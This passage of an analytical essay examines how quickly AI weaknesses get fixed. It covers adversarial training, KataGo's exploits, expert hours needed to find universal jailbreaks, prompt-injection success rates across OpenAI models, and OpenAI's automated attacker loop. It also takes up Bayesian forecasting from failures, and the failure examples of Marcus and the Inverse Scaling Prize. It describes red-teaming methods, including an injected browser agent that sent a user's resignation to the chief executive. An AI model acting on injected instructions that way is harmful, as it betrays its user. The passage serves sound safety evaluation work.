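Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers to resist attacks. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 of the attacked examples to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples from the pool and ordinary data. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Further rounds brought the rate below 5% for models of every size, and the protection also worked against a stronger version of the same attack.

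Adversarial training took very little computation. For Pythia models on the spam task, using 0.001% as much as the original training cut the attack's success rate from 50% to under 10% at one attack budget. Accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or rose, whereas defended image classifiers and the heavily defended copy of KataGo had lost some average performance.

Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more computation that they used more overall. A large model that started with an advantage kept it but did not increase it.

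Size made more difference when the attack changed. Against a mildly altered version, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. Against a more heavily altered version, no model was reliably protected. The same repair can therefore give a larger model wider protection, but only within limits. The experiments on KataGo did not test whether size has this effect.

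### What attackers and defenders pay

The attacks' success rate rose smoothly as the researchers used more computation on them, whether or not a model had trained against attacks. A claim that a model resists an attack therefore means little unless it states how much computation the attacker used.

Let $D$ be the computation a defender spends on adversarial training, and $A$ the computation an attacker then needs to succeed 2% of the time. Howe and colleagues' results follow roughly

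$$A\propto D^{s},\qquad s<1,$$

for each size of model. If $s$ were 0.5, for example, doubling $D$ would raise $A$ by only about 41%, so an attacker who also doubled their spending would succeed more often than before. At every size tested, attackers gained when both sides doubled their spending.

The balance moved toward the defender as models grew. If that continued, a sufficiently large model would take more compute to attack than to defend, but this extrapolates from models of at most 12 billion parameters. The value of $s$ also measures only whether the attacker's or the defender's compute grows faster. In these experiments, the attacker spent compute on every input, while the defender trained the model once.

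### Expert hours to find a universal jailbreak

Outside such experiments, an attacker's effort is often measured in a skilled person's time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. The institute, a government body, works with developers to look for universal jailbreaks, which succeed across a wide range of harmful requests. It found one in every system it tested.

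For requests about biological misuse, an expert needed ten minutes to break one leading system and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to break another released six months later.

This comparison mixes the repair of a known weakness with a fall in exploitability. The expert broke the first system with an already public jailbreak, so the ten minutes don't include the time spent inventing it. The second system required a new jailbreak, so its developers had dealt with the public attacks, but the figures don't show how much harder it had become to invent a new one. The institute doesn't name the systems, and they may come from different companies.

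The result also depends heavily on which systems and requests the institute compares. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, while others took experts many hours to break. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies (2025) gave jailbreaking times of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. This thirtyfold difference between kinds of request is nearly as large as the difference between the two systems.

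OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the institute took six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for the model's safeguards against malicious hacking. The earlier figure of about seven hours was for biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, so the two figures don't show that progress had stalled. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

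Expert time may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. If attackers adopt such techniques, jailbreaking a model could take fewer hours of human work even if the model has not changed.

### Injection tests across OpenAI's models

OpenAI has repeatedly published prompt injection results in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. The GPT-5.5 card covers four generations of models on known attacks delivered through connectors, which let a model read data from other services. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the next two models on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks. The table gives the attackers' success rates, so lower is better for the model.

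| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks through connectors | 35.1% | 2.9% | 0.2% | 3.7% | – | – |
| Gray Swan, at least one success in 15 attempts | – | – | – | – | 27.0% | 8.5% |

The two rows measure different things, so the rise from 3.7% to 27.0% does not mean that GPT-5.6 Sol was less robust than GPT-5.5.

In the first row, most of the improvement came in a single generation. GPT-5.2 failed about a twelfth as often as GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.4 hardly failed at all. GPT-5.5 then failed more often than GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4, even though the attacks were already known. OpenAI gave no margin of error for these figures, so part of the change may be chance, but a later model doesn't necessarily keep all the protection of an earlier one.

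The Gray Swan benchmark contains 1,810 attacks from competitions held in early 2026. Its figures depend strongly on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

GPT-5.6 Sol's 27.0% attack success rate over 15 attempts corresponds to a per-attempt success rate $p$ of about 2.1%, and Astra's 8.5% corresponds to about 0.6%. After 100 attempts, the same formula gives 88% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 45% for Astra. The real figures would probably rise more slowly, because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others and repeated attempts at those mostly fail. Even so, a low per-attempt success rate gives limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying.

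Astra's improvement may not come entirely from the model itself, because OpenAI reports the result for a version with safeguards enabled. The competitions also took place months before Astra's release, so nobody had designed the attacks to beat it.

OpenAI's own tests show higher rates of resistance. Astra withstood 99.79% of hidden instructions in outside material, up from 96.23%, so the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18. It also withstood 99.99% of direct injections, where the user tries to override instructions from OpenAI or from an application's developer. OpenAI has retired the connectors test because recent models score too close to 100% for the results to be informative. It had already replaced its jailbreak test with a harder one before GPT-5.4 for a similar reason. Each test therefore covers only a few models.

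### What a fixed set of jailbreaks can measure

OpenAI tested Astra on a fixed set of jailbreaks that it had collected from automated attackers targeting its earlier models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than Astra on this set, as OpenAI expected, because the attackers had selected prompts that worked on past models. This kind of selection can make a newer model look much more robust than an older one even when the two are equally robust. If each is vulnerable to a tenth of all possible attacks, and their vulnerabilities are unrelated, then on a set made up of the older model's failures, the older model would score 0% and the newer one 90%.

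OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that had supplied none of Astra's training data. This tests whether Astra learned something more general than how to handle one attacker, but it doesn't remove the bias in favour of the newer model.

A second test comes closer to measuring exploitability. Attackers converse with the model and adjust to its answers, and the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. OpenAI ran this test without the separate safeguards that protect its products. It found that Astra did better than earlier models, even though the attackers were quite different from those used in Astra's training. OpenAI calls this "promising evidence of robustness generalization".

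### Training against an automated attacker

OpenAI described the process behind these gains in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which concerns an agent that operates a web browser for its user. The process is a loop:

1. OpenAI trains a language model by reinforcement learning to find injections that make the agent do something harmful.
2. The attacker tries out its ideas on a simulation of the agent and uses the results to improve them. It can see the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders.
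3. When the attacker discovers a new class of successful attacks, OpenAI trains the agent further, with priority given to the attacks that currently beat it.
4. OpenAI also uses the failures to improve the monitoring and instructions that surround the agent, then releases the updated version and continues the search.

The attacker found one failure in which a user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. Some other attacks led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. The attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports.

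The attacker has much the same role as the exploiters in AlphaStar's league, but here progress in language models strengthens both sides. OpenAI builds the attacker from its most capable models, so the attacker also benefits from better reasoning and planning. Greater average strength therefore doesn't guarantee that the defender will gain an advantage over the attacker.

Outside testers also help developers find and fix weaknesses, but more slowly. OpenAI processed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from the UK AI Security Institute. Some led OpenAI to change the product or its policy enforcement, and others led it to train its classifiers, which are separate models that detect harmful use.

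By 2026 the automated attacker was called GPT-Red. IT Brief UK reports that in OpenAI's tests it could compromise nearly every model up to GPT-5.5. Once GPT-Red was trained, OpenAI used it to generate injections for training GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, resisted 99.95% of GPT-Red's direct injections. It also failed a sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of direct injections, according to The Hacker News (2026).

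The loop can therefore repair known failures within one generation. The 99.95% figure is weaker evidence about exploitability, because the model had trained on attacks from the same attacker. KataGo's first repair also looked successful until researchers retrained the adversary. A comparable test would continue training GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 Sol and record how much computation GPT-Red needed to find successful attacks again.

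In its account of the browser agent, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams aimed at people and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It said it aimed to make attacks harder and more expensive. Nine months later, it reported that Astra withstood 99.99% of direct injections in its tests. The two statements are compatible because a model can resist nearly every attack in a test while new attacks remain undiscovered.

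### Growth in capability over the same period

Average performance rose quickly while these weaknesses remained. The UK AI Security Institute found that the best models' success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from less than 5% in late 2023 to more than 40% by mid-2025. The length of hacking tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate doubled at least every eight months or so, and the institute later reported that the pace had increased. Every system it tested for jailbreaks during this period was vulnerable, so the existence of a jailbreak did not indicate that capability was about to level off.

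More capable models weren't much harder to attack either. The institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. The test scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance ($R^2$ = 0.097). The institute concluded that resistance depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its safeguards.

That comparison doesn't show whether a model's weakness predicts how much its successor improves. OpenAI's system cards allow a rough check, because they also report scores on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to questions from clinicians. Longer answers tend to score higher on this test, so OpenAI publishes scores with and without an adjustment for length. The last two columns show how much the next model in the series improved on each score.

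| Model | Known injections that succeeded | Adjusted health score | Next model's gain, adjusted | Next model's gain, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 35.1% | 39.6 | +6.3 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.9% | 45.9 | +2.2 | +1.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | 48.1 | +3.7 | +5.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.7% | 51.8 | +8.7 | +6.9 |

With the adjustment, the two models that were easiest to attack, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, were followed by the two largest gains. This is weak evidence that exploitable agents improve faster, because with four models the same pattern would arise by chance one time in six. The pattern also disappears without the adjustment, because GPT-5.1 is then followed by the second-smallest gain. Part of GPT-5.2's adjusted gain also made up for an earlier drop, since GPT-5.1 had scored 6.6 points below GPT-5.

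Four models and one health test are far too few to establish a relationship in either direction. The intervals between releases also varied, and OpenAI changed much more than robustness from one model to the next. In the table, the two measures move in opposite directions from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, which scored higher on the health test but was easier to attack with known injections.

Added safeguards also make it harder to compare generations, because a jailbreak that fails against the complete system may still work on the model inside it. OpenAI strengthened its protections against malicious hacking with every launch after February 2026, and for GPT-5.6 it added classifiers that read the model's internal activity. Experts testing GPT-5.5's safeguards against biological misuse could still jailbreak the model itself with sustained effort, but a separate classifier identified the most serious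 jailbreaks and the final system blocked them.

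## How much one observed failure should change a forecast

Few forecasters have four generations of a system to compare. Usually they have one striking failure, such as AlphaGo's loss to Lee Sedol or a chatbot's inability to count, and must decide how far to change their minds. To apply Bayes' rule, the forecaster estimates how probable the failure was under each of two hypotheses about the agent and divides one probability by the other to get the likelihood ratio. The forecaster then multiplies the prior odds of the hypotheses by this ratio.

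### One loss in five games

Suppose an agent loses either 2% or 20% of its games against strong opponents. (The higher figure matches David Silver's recollection that AlphaGo had a delusion in about one game in five.) If the games are independent and the agent loses each with probability $p$, the probability of exactly one loss in five is

$$5p(1-p)^4.$$

The probability of losing exactly one game in five is about 0.09 for an agent that loses 2% of its games and 0.41 for one that loses 20%, a likelihood ratio of 4.4. After seeing that result, a forecaster who thought the two rates equally likely should put 82% on the higher one, and a forecaster who had put 10% on it should now put 33%. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, already knew about the program's "delusions", its persistent misjudgments of some positions, so he learned very little from its one loss to Lee Sedol.

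We can't tell from the score alone whether AlphaGo was superhuman with bugs, as Yudkowsky thought, or only somewhat better than Lee, because either kind of player could lose one game in five.

### A failure that someone went looking for

The calculation changes when a huge targeted search finds the failure. Suppose a search like the one that found KataGo's ring weakness succeeds 90% of the time against agents that are fairly hard to exploit, and 99% of the time against agents that are easy to exploit. The likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. A forecaster who initially gave a 50% chance that the agent was easy to exploit would move to 52%.

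A failed search is far more informative than a successful one only if the search method is likely to work against this kind of agent. If the method nearly always works, a search fails with probability 0.10 against the harder agents and 0.01 against the easier ones, which is ten to one in favour of robustness. If there is an even chance that the method can't work at all, the probabilities become 0.55 and 0.505, and the ratio falls to 1.09. Stopping a search too early also weakens the evidence. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, report that their adversary took about 200 million training steps to beat KataGo playing without search, and another 300 million before it could reliably beat KataGo at 4,096 visits. Had they stopped at 400 million, they might have concluded that KataGo's search protected it.

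The failure rate also depends on the kind of opponent, so there is no single rate to estimate. Kellin Pelrine beat a top Go program 14 games to 1 by targeting a weakness, as Marcus noted. If the program had a 20% chance of losing each game against any opponent, a result at least that lopsided would occur about twice in a billion matches.

The effort it took to find a failure is usually more informative than the fact that one was found. An expert who has allowed ten days to break an agent is much more likely to succeed in one day if the agent is an easy target than if it is a hard one. But this effort is evidence of how exploitable the agent is now, and may not predict how fast it will improve. KataGo's premature passing took about a hundredth as much computation to find as the ring weakness, yet a single rule fixed it, while the ring weakness survived several repairs.

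### From the failure rate to the speed of repair

To get from a failure to a forecast of repair, the forecaster needs a further premise that links the two. Let $E$ be the observed loss and $r$ the agent's failure rate. Among agents whose weaknesses are quick to repair, the probability of the loss is

$$P(E\mid \text{quick})=\sum_r P(E\mid r)\,P(r\mid \text{quick}),$$

and the same formula holds for agents that are slow to repair. If both groups contain the same mixture of failure rates, the two probabilities are equal. The likelihood ratio for repair speed is then exactly 1, whatever happened in the five games.

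Suppose instead that 60% of the slow agents and 40% of the quick ones lose a fifth of their games, and that the rest of each group lose 2%. The probability of exactly one loss in five games is then 0.28 for slow agents and 0.22 for quick ones, a ratio of 1.3. A forecaster who began at even odds would put 56% on slow repair. The ratio is far below the original 4.4, even though this example assumes a fairly strong link between frequent losses and slow repair. If frequent failures speed up learning, so that the 60% and 40% are swapped, the same loss becomes evidence for quick repair.

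Facts about the particular weakness, such as how rarely the situation arises in training, can be a better basis for a forecast. A situation that occurs once in a million games would have come up about 29 times in AlphaGo Zero's 29 million games of self-play, which gives a network very little to learn from. As with KataGo's rings, estimating this frequency helps predict whether ordinary training alone will fix the weakness.

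The forecast should also depend on whether a fix carries over to variants of the failure. A developer can test this by training the agent on some versions and attacking it with others held back from training. If the fix doesn't carry over, the total repair time is the time to repair one version multiplied by the number of versions, which may be unknown. Progress then depends mainly on how easily the developer can generate more cases. OpenAI could put Pajkatt's wand into as many training games as it liked, and Libratus could calculate a response to a new bet size overnight. A failure that only a few experts can produce by hand yields far fewer examples.

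A forecast can start from the repair record of similar systems. Suppose developers fixed eight of ten comparable weaknesses within a year. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, gives a 9/12, or 75%, chance of fixing the next one within a year. Deciding what counts as fixed is difficult. In May 2023, KataGo's ring weakness would have counted as fixed if the test replayed the old attack, but not if it retrained the adversary.

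### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

Software engineers face a similar problem when they decide whether a program is ready for release. Reliability growth models estimate how many faults remain from the times between discoveries. In the model that Jelinski and Moranda proposed in 1972, a program starts with $N$ faults, testers come across each of them at the same rate $\phi$, and programmers remove each one on discovery without adding any. After $i$ repairs, the expected wait until the next discovery is

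$$\frac{1}{\phi\,(N-i)}.$$

Suppose testers at first found a fault about every 100 hours, and after five repairs they find one every 200 hours. The discovery rate has halved, so half of the faults must be gone and five remain.

The model assumes that testers keep searching in the same way, but an adaptive attacker switches to whatever still works after each repair. The attacks on KataGo fit the model badly because each new ring adversary took less computation to train than the one before. When waits shorten like this, the model gives no finite estimate of $N$. But each later adversary began with what an earlier one had learned, so the lack of a finite estimate doesn't mean KataGo's faults are endless. It is also unclear whether all the ring attacks should count as one fault or many.

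The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind, without requiring a count of faults. If testers have recorded $n$ failures and $s$ kinds of failure have occurred exactly once, that chance is about $s/n$. With 200 recorded failures and 12 kinds that occurred once, it is 6%. The estimate works if every failure is an independent draw from the same source, as it might be when ordinary customers run into problems by accident. An opponent who knows which kinds the developer has fixed will look only for others, so the chance that the opponent's next success will be of a new kind is close to 100%.

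Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, deal with failures that may never have occurred in testing at all. A language model's answers vary, so a prompt that it refuses a thousand times might still succeed once in ten thousand. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Their method amounts to assuming that, for large $n$,

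$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-k},$$

where they fit the constants $C$ and $k$ to the ten most dangerous prompts in a small test.

For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 succeeds with probability 0.01%, and the worst in 1,000 with probability 0.1%. The negative natural logarithm of the probability has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by a quarter with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst prompt in 100,000 will succeed about 2% of the time. If the probability instead kept rising tenfold at each step, it would reach 10%.

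Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. Across a wider range of settings, they did so 72% of the time. The method underestimated the figure in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts. The longest forecasts covered a thousand times as many prompts as the test.

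The forecast assumes that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same source. Jones and colleagues study attackers who do not adapt, but they note that real attackers may adjust their prompts to the model. If an attacker invents a new kind of prompt, it comes from a different source than the ten worst cases did, so the fitted curve gives no information about it. The forecast also assumes that the model stays the same. A developer who retrains the model has to measure the curve again, preferably with prompts written after the retraining.

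The method is still useful for planning an attack or a defence because it accounts for cost. Jones and colleagues used it to forecast whether many prompts from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one would produce the most dangerous prompt. Their forecasts were correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more common answer. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were correct 79% of the time.

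### Marcus's examples on later models

Another way to learn how long failures last is to test new systems on old failures. Gary Marcus's examples are the best known. In January 2020 he listed simple questions that OpenAI's GPT-2 got wrong. For example, when asked how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and adds another, GPT-2 answered five. In August, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published failures of its successor, GPT-3. In one, GPT-3 was given a story about a person who adds a spoonful of grape juice to cranberry juice, and it continued the story with the person drinking the mixture and dying.

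Scott Alexander retested some of these failures in his 2022 blog post *My Bet* (Astral Codex Ten). A newer version of GPT-3 correctly answered between five and seven of nine questions that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly he marked them, and scored 4.5 out of 6 on questions that the original GPT-3 had failed. He also tried questions similar to the GPT-2 ones, in case OpenAI had taught the model the published examples. He concluded that the next model tends to correct each failure within a year or two.

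In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) then reran almost their whole original set, including the questions GPT-3 had answered correctly. The share of successes rose from 45% to 50%, and clear failures fell from 45% to 40%. Some answers got worse. When asked how many frogs are on a log if it starts with six, two leave and then three more join, the 2020 version correctly answered seven, but the 2022 version answered five.

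Much of the difference between the two retests could come from Alexander's choice of questions. He retested only past failures, so he could find improvement but not deterioration, as Davis and Marcus pointed out. If a model gets each question right half the time, at random, and never improves, a retest of only its failures will still show it getting about half of them right. The success rate on the full set was 50%, and at that rate four or more correct answers out of six would happen by chance about one time in three. Alexander's results are therefore compatible with the small improvement that Davis and Marcus measured.

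OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the LessWrong post *GPT 4 solves Gary Marcus induced flubs* reports that it answered all fifteen of Alexander's questions correctly. A model with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly would do that about once in 33,000 attempts, so chance doesn't explain the result. Readers suspected that the published examples had entered GPT-4's training data. One of them rephrased a couple and found that GPT-4 did just as well. That is encouraging, but it is a very small test.

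New failures were also easy to find. Readers of the same post caught GPT-4 misidentifying the third word of a sentence, and Marcus complained that it could not understand the word "third". By August, Arkoudas (2023) had tested the model on 21 new problems for *GPT-4 Can't Reason*. He called its improvement over GPT-3.5 impressive but remained highly sceptical that it could reason.

### When larger models did worse

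Marcus's examples test whether a failure disappears, while the Inverse Scaling Prize looked for tasks on which models get worse as they grow. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the contest drew 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11. Entrants developed their tasks on GPT-3, and the organisers then checked them on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, which guarded against tasks that only suited the quirks of one model series. No task earned the first or second prize, partly because none showed convincingly that the failure would matter in practice.

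A forecaster who extended the downward lines would have expected larger models to do even worse. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested Google's PaLM, whose largest version used about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose on six of the eleven tasks, rose throughout on one, and kept falling on only four.

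Wei and colleagues suggest that many of the tasks contain an easier task that distracts the model. In one, the model must pick which of two animals a beagle is not a type of. A small model can't handle the format and guesses. A medium-sized one connects "beagle" with "dog" but doesn't account for the word "not", so it confidently gives the wrong answer. A large enough model accounts for the "not". If this is right, a falling score can mean that the model is partway to learning the task. Wei and colleagues call the explanation speculative and did not test it.

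An upturn doesn't mean that a model has mastered the task either. PaLM's largest version often did no better than its smallest, and on the negation questions even the best version was close to guessing. PaLM's trend was also an unreliable guide to GPT-4, for which McKenzie and colleagues give some results:

| Task | PaLM's trend as it grew | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge a bet by its odds, not by how it turned out | Fell, then rose | 100% |
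| Accept a valid argument of the form "if P then Q; not Q; so not P" | Fell, then rose | Almost perfect |
| Solve an equation after examples that mostly share one answer | Rose | Almost perfect |
| Choose the fact that adds new information | Fell | Good |
| Break a repeating pattern when told to | Fell | Mixed |
| End a famous saying with a different word | Fell, then rose slightly | Worse than guessing |

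GPT-4 did well at choosing the informative fact, a task on which PaLM's scores had kept falling. But GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model on the famous sayings, where PaLM's scores had begun to recover.

Performance can also improve with scale and then decline. In one task, models had to repeat or capitalise sentences and ignore any commands in them. They improved up to about $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations of training, then got worse as they became better at following instructions, including the ones they should have ignored. McKenzie and colleagues thought that vulnerability to such prompt injections was especially likely to keep growing with scale, although they believed that changes to training could reduce it. OpenAI has since trained its models specifically against prompt injection, and later models are much more resistant to it in the company's own tests. Those tests differ from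 the earlier task, so the result doesn't refute the forecast about scale, but it shows how much a forecast can depend on whether a developer decides to address a weakness.

Researchers continue to find downward trends. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which models become less accurate when they reason for longer. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 benchmark problems on which larger models do worse. These make up between 3.9% and 11.3% of each benchmark. On these problems, Llama models with 2 to 13 billion parameters score 48–68%, and those with 70 to 405 billion score 41–54%. Some of that gap comes from selection, since the researchers chose problems on which large models did worse. But the same pattern appears in four families of models, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

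### A fixed test and an opponent who searches again

Scores on a fixed test can rise very quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. When the test was released in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50% (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July (ARC Prize Foundation, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% using the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games (ARC Prize Foundation, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

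The 0.50% alone gave forecasters little reason to expect the weakness to last for years, because ARC Prize designs its tests to be easy for people and hard for current AI systems. A low score at release was likely whether progress would be fast or slow, much as a huge targeted search is likely to succeed against any agent. Part of what looks like a model's weakness can also lie in the software around it. Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, which used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context.

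The games in ARC-AGI-3 did not change in response to Astra. Alexander's fifteen questions also stayed the same when GPT-4 came out, as did the eleven prize-winning tasks when Wei and colleagues tested PaLM. KataGo's opponents, however, trained a new adversary after each repair. To do the same with ARC-AGI-3, a designer would study Astra and keep inventing games until it failed one that people find easy.

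A critic searching for failures can keep finding them long after the agent has improved a great deal. Suppose the critic tries 100 new questions. At a failure rate of 20%, it is virtually certain to find at least one failure, and at 2% the chance is still 87%. The number of attempts per failure would clearly show this tenfold improvement, but someone who saw only the critic's best example would hardly notice it.

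In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus offered to bet Alexander that, with unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find many failures of reasoning within a day. He allowed that there might be fewer absurd answers per attempt than with GPT-3. Alexander had claimed that most of the flaws on Marcus's lists quickly disappeared in later models, and he restated this in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat contra Marcus on AI scaling*. Both could be right, because Marcus was predicting the result of a new search and Alexander the result of a fixed test.

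### Missing understanding or gaps in training

Marcus bases his case on kinds of failure rather than any single example. He and Davis had grouped the failures into categories such as physical, social and biological reasoning and keeping track of objects. Marcus conceded that newer models got some of the old questions right, but argued that the general problems remained because the models had no internal model of how the world works. In his view, more text made a correct answer to any given question more likely without giving the models that internal model. He develops this argument in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*. In *A knockout blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, he adds that newer models trained to reason at length still failed on classic puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi when the puzzles went beyond the models' training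 data.

If he is right, repairs should fix the published cases and close variants, but new examples of the same kind should be almost as easy to find as before. KataGo provides some of the best evidence for this, because its networks had to learn different rings almost one by one.

The opposing view is that these failures are gaps that more or better training will fill. Its best evidence is that models stopped making particular mistakes without anyone building in the ability that critics said they lacked. GPT-4 answered Marcus's questions about physical objects, although OpenAI had not, as far as outsiders know, added a separate component for reasoning about objects. In some cases, models already had the ability they seemed to lack. When Wei and colleagues included one worked example in the prompt, with its reasoning written out, PaLM models of every size became almost perfect at the "if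 P then Q" arguments. The models' weights hadn't changed, so they must already have been capable of the inference.

Alexander wrote that the corrections do not prove Marcus wrong, since a program can stop making one silly mistake after another and still have nothing like human intelligence. A commenter on the LessWrong post about GPT-4 proposed a fairer test. If a kind of problem really is hard for language models, someone should be able to build a benchmark of such problems on which models keep doing poorly over time. Another commenter defended critics against the charge of moving the goalposts, arguing that no one has an exact definition of flexible human intelligence and that each important new failure is relevant to whether a model has it.

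The two sides' most useful disagreement is about new cases. To test it, a critic could write 200 questions of one kind before a model's release, keep them private, and give them to both the old and new models. If the new model's failure rate fell as much on these as on the published questions, the fix would apply to that kind of question in general. The comparison of 45% and 50% comes closest to this test, but Davis and Marcus had published their questions before the second run, and the models are now several generations old. The test is more important when training data is secret. After GPT-4's release, Marcus complained that without knowing its training data, nobody could predict which problems it would fail.

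### Which failures people remember

Forecasters often rely on remembered cases to estimate how often failures in similar systems get fixed, and fame distorts that estimate. A well-known failure attracts developers' attention and may enter the training data, so it is likely to disappear sooner than an obscure one. Suppose testers find 100 failures, of which 20 become famous. Within a year, developers fix 18 of the famous ones and 32 of the other 80. The true repair rate is 50%, but someone who checks only the famous cases will find 90%.

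Persistent failures can produce the opposite error. People still discuss KataGo's weakness against rings of stones because the repairs kept failing, but few outside Go remember the Flying Dagger, a weakness that KataGo's developers largely fixed. A forecaster who draws on the weaknesses still in the news will think that most weaknesses last for years.

Some faults go unnoticed until someone searches for them. Gleave and colleagues suggest that KataGo's premature passing may have lasted for years because it did not affect games under human rules. If people had been able to win by exploiting it, someone might have found and fixed it much earlier. How long a weakness lasts before it is discovered therefore partly reflects how little it mattered to users. It shows that ordinary training hadn't removed the fault, but not how long a developer who knew about it would have needed to fix it.
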